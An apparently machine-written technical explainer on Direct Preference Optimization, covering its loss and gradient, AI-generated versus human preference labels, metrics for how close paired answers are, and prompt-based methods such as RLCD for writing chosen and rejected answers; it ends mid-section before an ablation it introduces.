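# AI-generated preference pairs for Direct Preference Optimization: contrastive and close pairs

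## What is Direct Preference Optimization, and what does a pair of answers tell it?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, a better one called the chosen answer and a worse one called the rejected answer. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning, and developers of leading models now use it widely.

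At first, people supplied most of the comparisons. Today most of the popular datasets for DPO are synthetic, meaning that language models write the answers and a strong model rates them, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Whoever builds such a dataset can also choose how much the two answers in a pair differ. A contrastive pair has a good answer and a plainly worse one, while the answers in a close pair differ little in wording or in quality. The effect of that choice on the model depends on how DPO uses a pair to change the model's parameters.

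### From imitation to comparison

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for an answer of ordinary length, so researchers work with its logarithm, a negative number such as −40.

A model that has only had its initial training on a large body of text tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. Lambert gives the untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and fragments of web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

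Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first of those later stages. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make each answer more probable, token by token. Someone has to write those answers, and the training data contains only examples to imitate. Comparisons ease both problems, because relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, and each comparison also includes an answer to avoid.

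### Reward models, Bradley-Terry and the KL penalty

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its formula is easiest to follow if we start with RLHF. In RLHF, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and people pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single quality score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

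People supply choices and the reward model supplies scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only their difference. To train the reward model, developers minimise $-\log\sigma$ of the chosen answer's lead, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

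The reward model then guides the training of the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. Left unchecked, this process can carry the policy into kinds of text on which the scores are no longer accurate, or shrink its output to a single high-scoring answer. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty:

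$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the policy $\pi$ with the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

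### The DPO loss

The penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute, so nobody can build the best policy straight from this formula. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

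$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for human choices that contains nothing but probabilities from two language models. Developers can fit it to preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling of answers during training. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

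$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\,(u_c-u_r)$$

Its symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected answer. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the whole answer $y$.
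- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. Its parameters never change, so its probabilities serve as a fixed starting line.
- $u_c$ is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability from the reference model to the policy, $\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)$, and $u_r$ is the same change for the rejected answer.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that developers set before training. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.
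- $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The quantity $m$ is the DPO margin: $\beta$ times the difference between the log-probability change of the chosen answer and that of the rejected one, each measured from the reference model. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, regroup the same four numbers in a useful way:

$$m=\beta\Big(\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]-\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

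The first bracket is the policy's gap between the two answers, and the second is the reference model's gap. The margin measures how much the policy has widened the gap it started with.

The KL constraint enters the loss implicitly, through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it, and no term computes the divergence itself. $\beta$ controls the strength of the constraint. To reach a margin of 1.4, the policy has to widen the log-probability gap between the two answers by 14 units when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 2.8 when $\beta$ is 0.5. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change is enough to satisfy the loss, so the policy stays closer to its starting point.

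### The gradient

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change of the parameters would increase it fastest. Training takes small steps in the opposite direction. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

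The large bracket contains two terms of equal weight, one that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and one that lowers that of the rejected answer. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales both. It approaches 1 when the policy has moved the wrong way on a pair and 0 when the policy has already widened the gap a lot, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

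### A worked example

In this example pair, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38. The table shows the start of training and two possible endpoints.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Outcome A | −36 | −48 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
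| Outcome B | −45 | −57 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so neither answer's probability has changed and the margin is 0. The loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693, and the gradient weight is 0.5. Every pair starts with these values, even this one, where the policy assigns the rejected answer about seven times the probability of the chosen one.

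In outcome A, the chosen answer has gained 4 units, making it about 55 times as likely as before, and the rejected answer has lost 10. Most people would expect this result from the method's name. The margin is 0.1 × (4 + 10) = 1.4, which lowers the loss to about 0.22 and the weight to about 0.20.

In outcome B, the chosen answer has lost 5 units and the rejected answer 19. The margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 19), again 1.4, so the loss and the weight are the same as in outcome A. But the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen answer than before training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it does not favour outcome A over outcome B. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers both probabilities in practice, as in outcome B.

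The policy can rank the two answers incorrectly even when the margin is positive. If the chosen answer had moved to −39.5 and the rejected one to −38.5, the margin would be 0.1, but the policy would still assign a higher probability to the rejected answer.

The label is a single bit that records which answer is better, but not why or by how much. Suppose a rater scores one pair of answers 9 and 2 out of 10, and another pair 6 and 5. Both pairs enter the loss in the same form, and both get a weight of 0.5 at the start of training. Lambert counts this equal treatment among the weaknesses of DPO, and several variants of the loss add a term for the size of the gap. In standard DPO, the model can learn how much better an answer is, or in what respect, only from the texts of the two answers.

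### How well the method works

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, the DPO model beat human-written reference summaries about 61 percent of the time. A model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, did so 57 percent of the time at its best setting. Human raters who compared summaries from the two models preferred the DPO summary 58 percent of the time.

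Lambert cites several later comparisons in which reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO, and he attributes DPO's continued use to its simplicity. He also says that the choice among DPO-like losses matters far less than the starting model and the data. If he is right, how developers build their pairs deserves more attention than which loss they use.

### Who writes the answers, and who labels them

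People or models can write the answers in a preference pair, and either can label one answer as better. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes examples of several combinations. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both the answers and the preferences came from people. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, a language model wrote both replies and a person marked the better one. For UltraFeedback, models wrote the answers and GPT-4 rated them. "AI-generated" can thus refer to the texts, the labels or both, and a claim about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

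Some recipes assign the labels in advance, without anyone comparing the answers. Lambert reports that for the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 models, the chosen answers came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion.

It also matters who wrote the answers, because the loss depends on the probabilities the model assigns to those particular texts. Answers are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them and off-policy if they came from another source. Gao and colleagues count answers as on-policy only if they come from the policy as it stands at each training step, so answers the starting model wrote in advance become off-policy once training has changed the model. DPO researchers often use the term more loosely, for any answers from the model the developers set out to train. Lambert uses it this way when he describes the Tülu 3 data, which mixed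 the model's own answers with those of many other models.

The original recipe for DPO samples both answers from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues also wanted to reuse existing datasets, but for the Anthropic dialogues they had no access to the model that wrote the answers. They therefore fine-tuned their own model on the chosen answers and used the result as the reference model, so that the answers in the pairs would be closer to what that model might write. If the policy would almost never write either answer, training adjusts the probabilities of text it rarely produces and affects what it does write only indirectly. DPO doesn't require a fixed dataset. Gao and colleagues note that developers can also have the current policy write new answers during training and get them labelled immediately.

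### Judges and reward models

A model that does the labelling is either a reward model or a judge. A reward model is specially trained to output a score. A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score or compare answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to set up a judge. The prompt explains the task, shows the two answers numbered 1 and 2, and ends where the verdict should come. The researchers then read the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token. The order of the answers can sway the verdict, especially with smaller judges, so they ran each comparison once in each order and averaged the results. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict brought its labels closer to people's.

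Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments of summaries against those of human raters, comparing several models with the same PPO baseline. When the model was much weaker than the baseline, winning only 17 percent of the human comparisons, two people agreed with each other 87 percent of the time and GPT-4 agreed with people about 85 percent of the time. With the DPO model, which was much closer to the baseline, agreement between people fell to 65 percent and agreement between GPT-4 and people to 67 or 70 percent, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 was about as good as a second human rater in both cases, but human and GPT-4 labels were both much less dependable when the answers were close in quality. The study was small, with 272 and 199 respondents for the two comparisons.

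### Why AI-generated pairs replaced human ones

The most obvious reason to use AI-generated preferences is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a larger difference. Ranking nine answers to one prompt with GPT-3.5-turbo cost ¥0.32 on average, while three human annotators cost ¥6.3 for a single pair. The lower cost makes larger datasets possible. Anthropic's human-labelled set holds about 170,000 dialogues, while Open-Hermes-Preferences has roughly a million AI-generated preferences.

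Using AI also gives developers more control over what the pairs compare. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares two answers using a written principle, so developers can change what the labels reward by changing the principle. When models write the answers too, developers can ask for a particular fault in one of them or decide in advance how different the two should be. Human annotators could do the same, but only slowly and at great expense.

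Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels on the same tasks, using reinforcement learning rather than DPO. Human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the supervised baseline in 71 percent of summaries, compared with 73 percent for the model trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, 88 percent of answers were harmless with AI labels and 76 percent with human labels. These results are good evidence that AI labels train models as well as human labels do for summaries and everyday conversation, but weaker evidence for harder material. *HRLAIF* found that AI labels were markedly less accurate on multiple-choice and mathematics problems than on open questions.

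*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, expresses the change in notation by replacing the human probability of preferring one answer with an AI's. Any bias in the AI's preferences passes into training. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic data have little noise but much bias. Random errors tend to average out over many pairs, but a judge that consistently prefers long answers, or its own style, biases the whole dataset in the same direction. Lambert adds that companies still use human data and regard them as a major technical advantage.

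The same preference for longer answers also distorts evaluation, because researchers use AI judges to measure the finished models too. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The test reports a win rate, which is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. This raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23 to 29 percent just by changing the length that the prompts asked for, so a gain of a few points on this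 test can still come partly from length.

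## What makes two answers close or far apart?

The label records only which answer is preferred, so what a model can learn from a pair depends on how the two answers differ. Text distance is how much their wording differs, and the quality gap is how much better the chosen answer is, according to a reward model, a judge or a checker. A large text distance doesn't imply a large quality gap, or vice versa.

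Consider the prompt "How many days does a leap year have?" with the chosen answer "A leap year has 366 days." The rejected answers in this table produce the four combinations of text distance and quality gap:

| Rejected answer | Word edits | Text distance | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leap year has 364 days. | 1 | Small | Large |
| A leap year contains 366 days. | 1 | Small | Small |
| It depends on the tides, so nobody can say in advance. | 11 | Large | Large |
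| There are 366: the usual 365, plus 29 February. | 9 | Large | Small |

Replacing "366" with "364" and replacing "has" with "contains" are both single edits, but only the wrong number makes the answer worse. When only the number differs, the preference label must be about the number. The answer about tides differs from the chosen one in content, length and tone, and the label doesn't show which difference made it worse. The answer that mentions 29 February is correct, so a label against it mostly reflects a preference for a certain style or length.

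### Two meanings of "contrastive"

Researchers use "contrastive" in two senses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), it means a large preference gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues use it for pairs that differ by a small, targeted edit, which they make by having a stronger model lightly revise an answer. They reason that when two answers have few irrelevant differences, it is clearer what the label rewards.

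*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes the literature as divided between maximising the quality gap and keeping the differences minimal. A pair can in principle do both, as the pair with 366 and 364 does. Researchers also call the DPO loss itself contrastive because it compares two answers, and in that sense every preference pair is contrastive.

From here on, "contrastive" means only that two answers differ greatly in quality, however similar or different their wording. "Close" always appears as "close in wording" or "close in quality."

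### Measuring the difference

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) uses two measures of distance and one of quality. Its text measure is token edit distance (Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the rejected answer into the chosen one. It takes little compute and needs no model beyond the tokeniser. But it tends to grow with the length of the answers, and moving a paragraph from the end to the beginning counts as many edits even if the content stays the same.

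An alternative is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in at least one. It ignores order and can disagree with edit distance. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared pairs of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with pairs from other models in UltraFeedback. The Llama pairs had an average Jaccard similarity of 39 percent and the UltraFeedback pairs 18 percent, yet the UltraFeedback pairs were slightly closer in edit distance, at 1,203 characters against 1,258. The lightly revised pairs were closest on both measures, but they still averaged 43 percent similarity and 1,108 character edits, so "minimal" revisions can change far more than one word.

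The second distance measure is the difference in log-probability under the reference model:

$$\Delta_p=\big|\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)\big|$$

One measure of distance is the absolute difference between two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model. The DPO margin includes the same difference with its sign. Two answers with no words in common can have the same probability, while one unexpected token can make an answer far less probable. The distance also depends on the model that developers plan to train. The same pairs of Gemma answers had an average difference of 92 under LLaMA-2-7B and 85 under LLaMA-3.2-1B.

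For the quality gap, Huang and Goyal use the reward margin, the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one:

$$\Delta_r=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

The gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers stays fixed during training, unlike the DPO margin. It is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label. Its size is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. *GapPO* (Chang, Sun and colleagues) gives the example of a pair that scores 4.8 and 1.2, a gap of 3.6, whereas the average gaps in Huang and Goyal's datasets are between about 0.01 and 0.04.

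Some developers skip the scoring and rely on the capability gap between the models that wrote the answers. They estimate the gap from benchmark results, human votes or the models' sizes. The gap describes average performance, so the weaker model can still write the better answer in a given pair. When Huang and Goyal paired answers from Gemma-2-9B with answers from the weaker Mistral-7B, their reward model scored Gemma's answer higher in about 70 percent of pairs.

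### The distance-calibrated reward margin

Huang and Goyal combine their three measures into a single score for a pair, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(\Delta_r)-0.5}{\Delta_e+\Delta_p+1}$$

Here $\Delta_e$ is the token edit distance, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Subtracting 0.5 makes the score 0 when the two answers are equally good, and the 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. The formula treats the reward margin as the useful difference between the answers and the distances as the total difference. A high score means that much of the difference between the answers is in quality.

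Suppose lightly revising an answer produces a pair with a reward margin of 1, an edit distance of 20 and a log-probability difference of 5. The numerator is 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231 and the denominator is 26, so DCRM is about 0.0089. Two long answers from different models might have a reward margin of 3, an edit distance of 500 and a log-probability difference of 100. The numerator rises to 0.453, but the denominator rises to 601, so DCRM falls to about 0.00075. The revised pair's DCRM is about twelve times as high, even though its reward margin is a third as large.

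The numerator cannot exceed 0.5, so a large quality gap can only partly compensate for distance. No pair with a denominator above about 56 can match the revised pair's DCRM, however much better its chosen answer is than its rejected one. This limit hardly matters in Huang and Goyal's data, because their reward margins are tiny. At that size, $\sigma(\Delta_r)-0.5$ is almost exactly a quarter of the margin, so DCRM is roughly a quarter of the reward margin divided by the distance.

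Closeness in wording doesn't guarantee a high score. The pair with "has" and "contains" would get a DCRM near 0, because its numerator is near 0. The formula also leaves out the answers' absolute quality, so a poor answer paired with a slightly worse one can score well. And it adds token edits to log-probability units without rescaling either. Huang and Goyal justify this by saying the two were similar in size in most settings, but for LLaMA-2-7B's own answers the averages were 427 token edits and 32 log-probability units, so edit distance made up most of the denominator.

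### Three ways of sourcing pairs

To see whether DCRM predicts how well training works, Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT with DPO for two passes through the data, with $\beta$ at 0.1. They used 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and scored answers with ArmoRM, a reward model that covers qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and the readability of code. They sourced the pairs in three ways:

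- **One model, ranked answers.** A single model writes five answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The writer can be the policy itself or another model.
- **Two models, ranked answers.** Two models write one answer each, and the reward model decides which is better.
- **Two models, fixed preference.** The pairs contain the same texts, but the stronger model's answer is always the chosen one.

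The table shows the averages for LLaMA-3.2-1B. The last column is the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Training pairs | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | Reward margin | DCRM × 1,000 | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | – | – | 14.15 |
| Own answers, ranked | 434 | 120 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 22.80 |
| LLaMA-3-8B answers, ranked | 427 | 61 | 0.020 | 0.038 | 27.81 |
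| Gemma-2-9B answers, ranked | 370 | 85 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 24.57 |
| Mistral-7B answers, ranked | 526 | 176 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 19.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, ranked | 542 | 228 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 20.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B always preferred to Mistral-7B | 542 | 228 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 10.31 (disputed) |

The ordering broadly follows DCRM, with one clear exception. The model's own answers have the highest DCRM by a factor of two, but training on answers from LLaMA-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B gave better results. Both are larger and more capable models, which DCRM doesn't measure. The other two policies did best when trained on their own ranked answers.

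The figure of 10.31 is uncertain. The paper's main results give 10.31 for the Gemma and Mistral pairs, but its full results give 17.79 for those pairs and 10.31 for pairs of Gemma and LLaMA-3-8B. The published version still contains this discrepancy. If 17.79 is correct, the model improved on its starting win rate of 14.15 instead of falling below it.

Huang and Goyal conclude that fixed preferences leave a model worse than it started, but their other results support this only in part. LLaMA-2-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 12.57 to 13.26, while its win rate without length control fell from 10.43 to 8.99. Both win rates rose for Gemma-2B. For all three policies, fixed preferences gave a lower length-controlled win rate than reward-model labels on the same texts, whichever figure is correct for LLaMA-3.2-1B. LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from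 23.3 to 18.6 percent with fixed preferences but only to 22.2 percent with reward-model labels.

Because the texts are identical, text distance can't explain this difference. The fixed rule reverses the reward model's ranking on about 30 percent of pairs, which halves the average reward margin. It also means that the chosen answers all share one model's habits, and LLaMA-2-7B began to write more emojis, as Gemma does. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got a similar result when they always chose answers from a much stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, over those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even the best checkpoint from DPO scored 5 points below the starting model on one version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

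Huang and Goyal also examined which differences the models learned. They had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the answers in 200 pairs from each dataset, then counted those that concerned a relevant quality, such as correctness, and favoured the chosen answer. For the Gemma and Mistral pairs, the share was 40 percent with reward-model labels and 36 percent with fixed preferences. They repeated the analysis on LLaMA-3.2-1B's answers before and after training. Relevant improvements made up 34 percent of the changes after training with reward-model labels and 23 percent after training with fixed preferences.

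### How well DCRM predicts improvement

Across their datasets, Huang and Goyal found a correlation of 0.59 between average DCRM and the gain in length-controlled win rate. The reward margin alone had a correlation of 0.43. Edit distance and log-probability difference had correlations of −0.51 and −0.55, so datasets with larger distances tended to produce smaller gains. The correlation with DCRM was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, another test with an AI judge, and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations. The gains levelled off once DCRM passed the value for LLaMA-3.2-1B's own answers.

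A correlation of 0.59 accounts for about a third of the variation in the gains. DCRM's lead over log-probability difference alone is small enough that a few more datasets could reverse it. The datasets also differ in more than closeness. Answers from the policy have a small log-probability difference and are also on-policy, so either property could be responsible for the gain. ArmoRM both labels the pairs and supplies the reward margin, so if it overrates a certain style, that style raises DCRM as if it were quality. The correlation is therefore reasonable evidence that DCRM helps to rank datasets of chat answers for models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't establish that closeness causes the improvement, or that the same ranking would hold for larger models or for mathematics.

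### Choosing closer pairs from the same answers

Huang and Goyal's reselection experiment comes closer to a causal test because the pool of answers stays the same. Developers with several scored answers to a prompt usually pair the best with the worst, which gives the largest reward margin. Huang and Goyal instead computed DCRM for every possible pair and kept the pair with the highest value. They call this best-of-$N^2$ pairing, where $N$ is the number of answers from each model, usually five. It adds little computation, since the answers and their scores already exist.

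For LLaMA-3.2-1B's own answers, reselection cut the average edit distance from 434 to 356 and the log-probability difference from 120 to 64, while the reward margin fell only from 0.042 to 0.036. The next table shows the length-controlled win rates for the two selection rules, with largest reward margin first and highest DCRM second in each cell.

| Source of answers | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2B |
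|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 22.36 → 22.41 | 22.80 → 24.77 | 27.03 → 28.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.49 → 17.42 | 19.43 → 21.73 | 22.96 → 26.71 |
| Two different models | 16.20 → 16.82 | 21.72 → 24.53 | 24.41 → 26.14 |

Several of these gains are small relative to the sampling error, which is about 1.4 points for a win rate of 20 percent on 805 prompts. But all nine are positive, which makes chance a less likely explanation, even though the comparisons share a judge and prompts. The gain was smallest for LLaMA-2-7B's own answers, where the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 16.67 to 16.07. Huang and Goyal suspect that this model's answers to a prompt are already so alike that reselection can't bring them much closer.

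Huang and Goyal then removed parts of the formula and reselected pairs from LLaMA-2-7B's own answers each time. Without the log-probability difference, the win rate was 22.10, close to the 22.41 of the full formula. Without edit distance, it rose to 24.04, although the Arena-Hard result fell. The reward margin mattered far more than either distance measure. Without it, the rule picks the closest pair, and the win rate dropped to 14.81, only slightly above the starting model's 12.57. They explain that the closest answers have lost most of their useful differences along with the irrelevant ones.

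## How does a model write the good and the bad answer on request?

Reselection can only use differences between existing answers. Developers can also choose the difference first and prompt a model to write it into the pair. They can have the model write a good and a bad answer separately, make a good answer worse, or make an ordinary answer slightly better.

### Two opposed instructions

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, had one model write both answers. RLCD stands for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, and it builds a pair in four steps:

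1. Take a prompt, such as a conversation that ends with a question from the user.
2. Make two copies and add a short description of the coming answer to each. For helpfulness, one copy has "giving a helpful response" and the other "giving an unhelpful response."
3. Have the model continue each copy.
4. Attach both answers to the original prompt, without the descriptions, and mark the answer from the positive copy as chosen.

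In one example, the user wants help spreading a damaging claim about someone. The chosen answer starts "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons" and warns of the consequences for the person's life. The rejected answer starts "By all means, please do." The instruction that produced each answer also supplies its label, so nobody has to compare the two. When the same model, LLaMA-7B, answered the unmodified prompt twice, both answers helped the user do harm. When used as the judge, the model still preferred one of them with a probability of 58 percent.

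Yang and colleagues require the positive prompt to be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality, and the wording of the two to match as closely as possible otherwise. If the positive prompt were a polite paragraph and the negative one a curt order, the answers might also differ in politeness and length, and the labels would train the model to favor both. Even a few extra words can have this effect. When the descriptions for harmless answers mentioned politeness, the trained model soon learned to start most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry," so the researchers removed many of those mentions.

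However, similar prompts don't produce similar texts, because the model writes each answer from scratch. The two answers about the damaging claim share almost no phrases. RLCD is designed to produce a large quality gap, but it doesn't control how much the texts differ.

Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs and then used it to train LLaMA-7B with PPO, leaving DPO for future work. For comparison, they repeated the process with AI-labelled pairs, which a LLaMA model produced by answering the same prompt twice and then judging its own answers. Human raters compared the two finished models on 200 examples per task, and GPT-4 compared them on 1,000. The human scores are scaled so that the two models' scores add up to 9.

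| Model that wrote the pairs | Task | Human score, RLCD / AI-labelled | GPT-4 preferred RLCD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Harmlessness | 5.62 / 3.38 | 84.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | Helpfulness | 5.88 / 3.12 | 85.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | Story outlines | 5.97 / 3.03 | 78.5 |
| LLaMA-30B | Harmlessness | 4.71 / 4.29 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA-30B | Helpfulness | 4.51 / 4.49 | 47.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | Story outlines | 4.76 / 4.24 | 35.9 |

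RLCD's large lead with the 7B model is mostly due to how badly that model judges. A reward model trained on the 7B model's labels agreed with human choices about harmlessness only 36 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. One trained on RLCD's pairs agreed 52 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues also had LLaMA judge and relabel the RLCD texts. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels to the one trained on the new labels in 76 to 89 percent of comparisons when LLaMA-7B was the judge, but in only 36 to 55 percent when LLaMA-30B was. Labelling by instruction is therefore most useful when no good judge is available. Today's judges are far stronger than either LLaMA model, so these results are weak evidence that the method would still win.

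The two instructions can ask for answers that differ in something other than correctness. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses one prompt for correct answers with fresh phrasing, and another for rejected answers that repeat an existing correct answer almost word for word. Both answers are meant to be correct, so the preference label rewards varied phrasing.

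### Catching pairs with the wrong label

A model doesn't always follow the negative prompt, and sampling is random, so the answer from the positive prompt is sometimes the worse one. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adds a check for this and trains with DPO instead of PPO. Its positive prompt tells the model that it follows strict ethical guidelines, and its negative prompt tells the model it can generate any kind of content. These prompts differ far more in wording than RLCD's.

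To check a pair, they reuse the two prompts. If $y_1$ is the answer written under the positive prompt $p_+$ and $y_2$ the one written under the negative prompt $p_-$, the score is

$$R=\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_1\mid p_-,x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_2\mid p_-,x)}$$

Each term measures how much more probable an answer is under the positive prompt than under the negative one. Suppose the first answer has a log-probability of −50 under the positive prompt and −62 under the negative one, while the second has −58 and −49. The terms are 12 and −9, so $R$ is 21. If the model had ignored the negative prompt and written two similar answers, the terms would be nearly equal and $R$ would be close to 0.

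Liu and colleagues limit $R$ to a fixed range, multiply it by a constant and subtract the result from the DPO margin inside the loss. A pair with a high score then starts training with a gradient weight above 0.5 and needs a larger margin before its loss is low, while a doubtful pair has less influence.

Low scores help identify doubtful pairs. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, GPT-4 preferred the answer from the positive prompt in only 35 percent of pairs with scores between 0 and 10, compared with 80 percent of pairs with scores above 30. Ties may account for part of the difference. The sign of $R$ matched GPT-4's choice in 77 percent of the pairs that Llama2-7B had written, while Llama2-7B's own choices as a judge matched in 56 percent. On answers from other sources, the score was right only 54 percent of the time, so it is useful for checking a model's own prompted pairs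 but not for judging answers in general.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the method and had GPT-4 compare the results with the full version:

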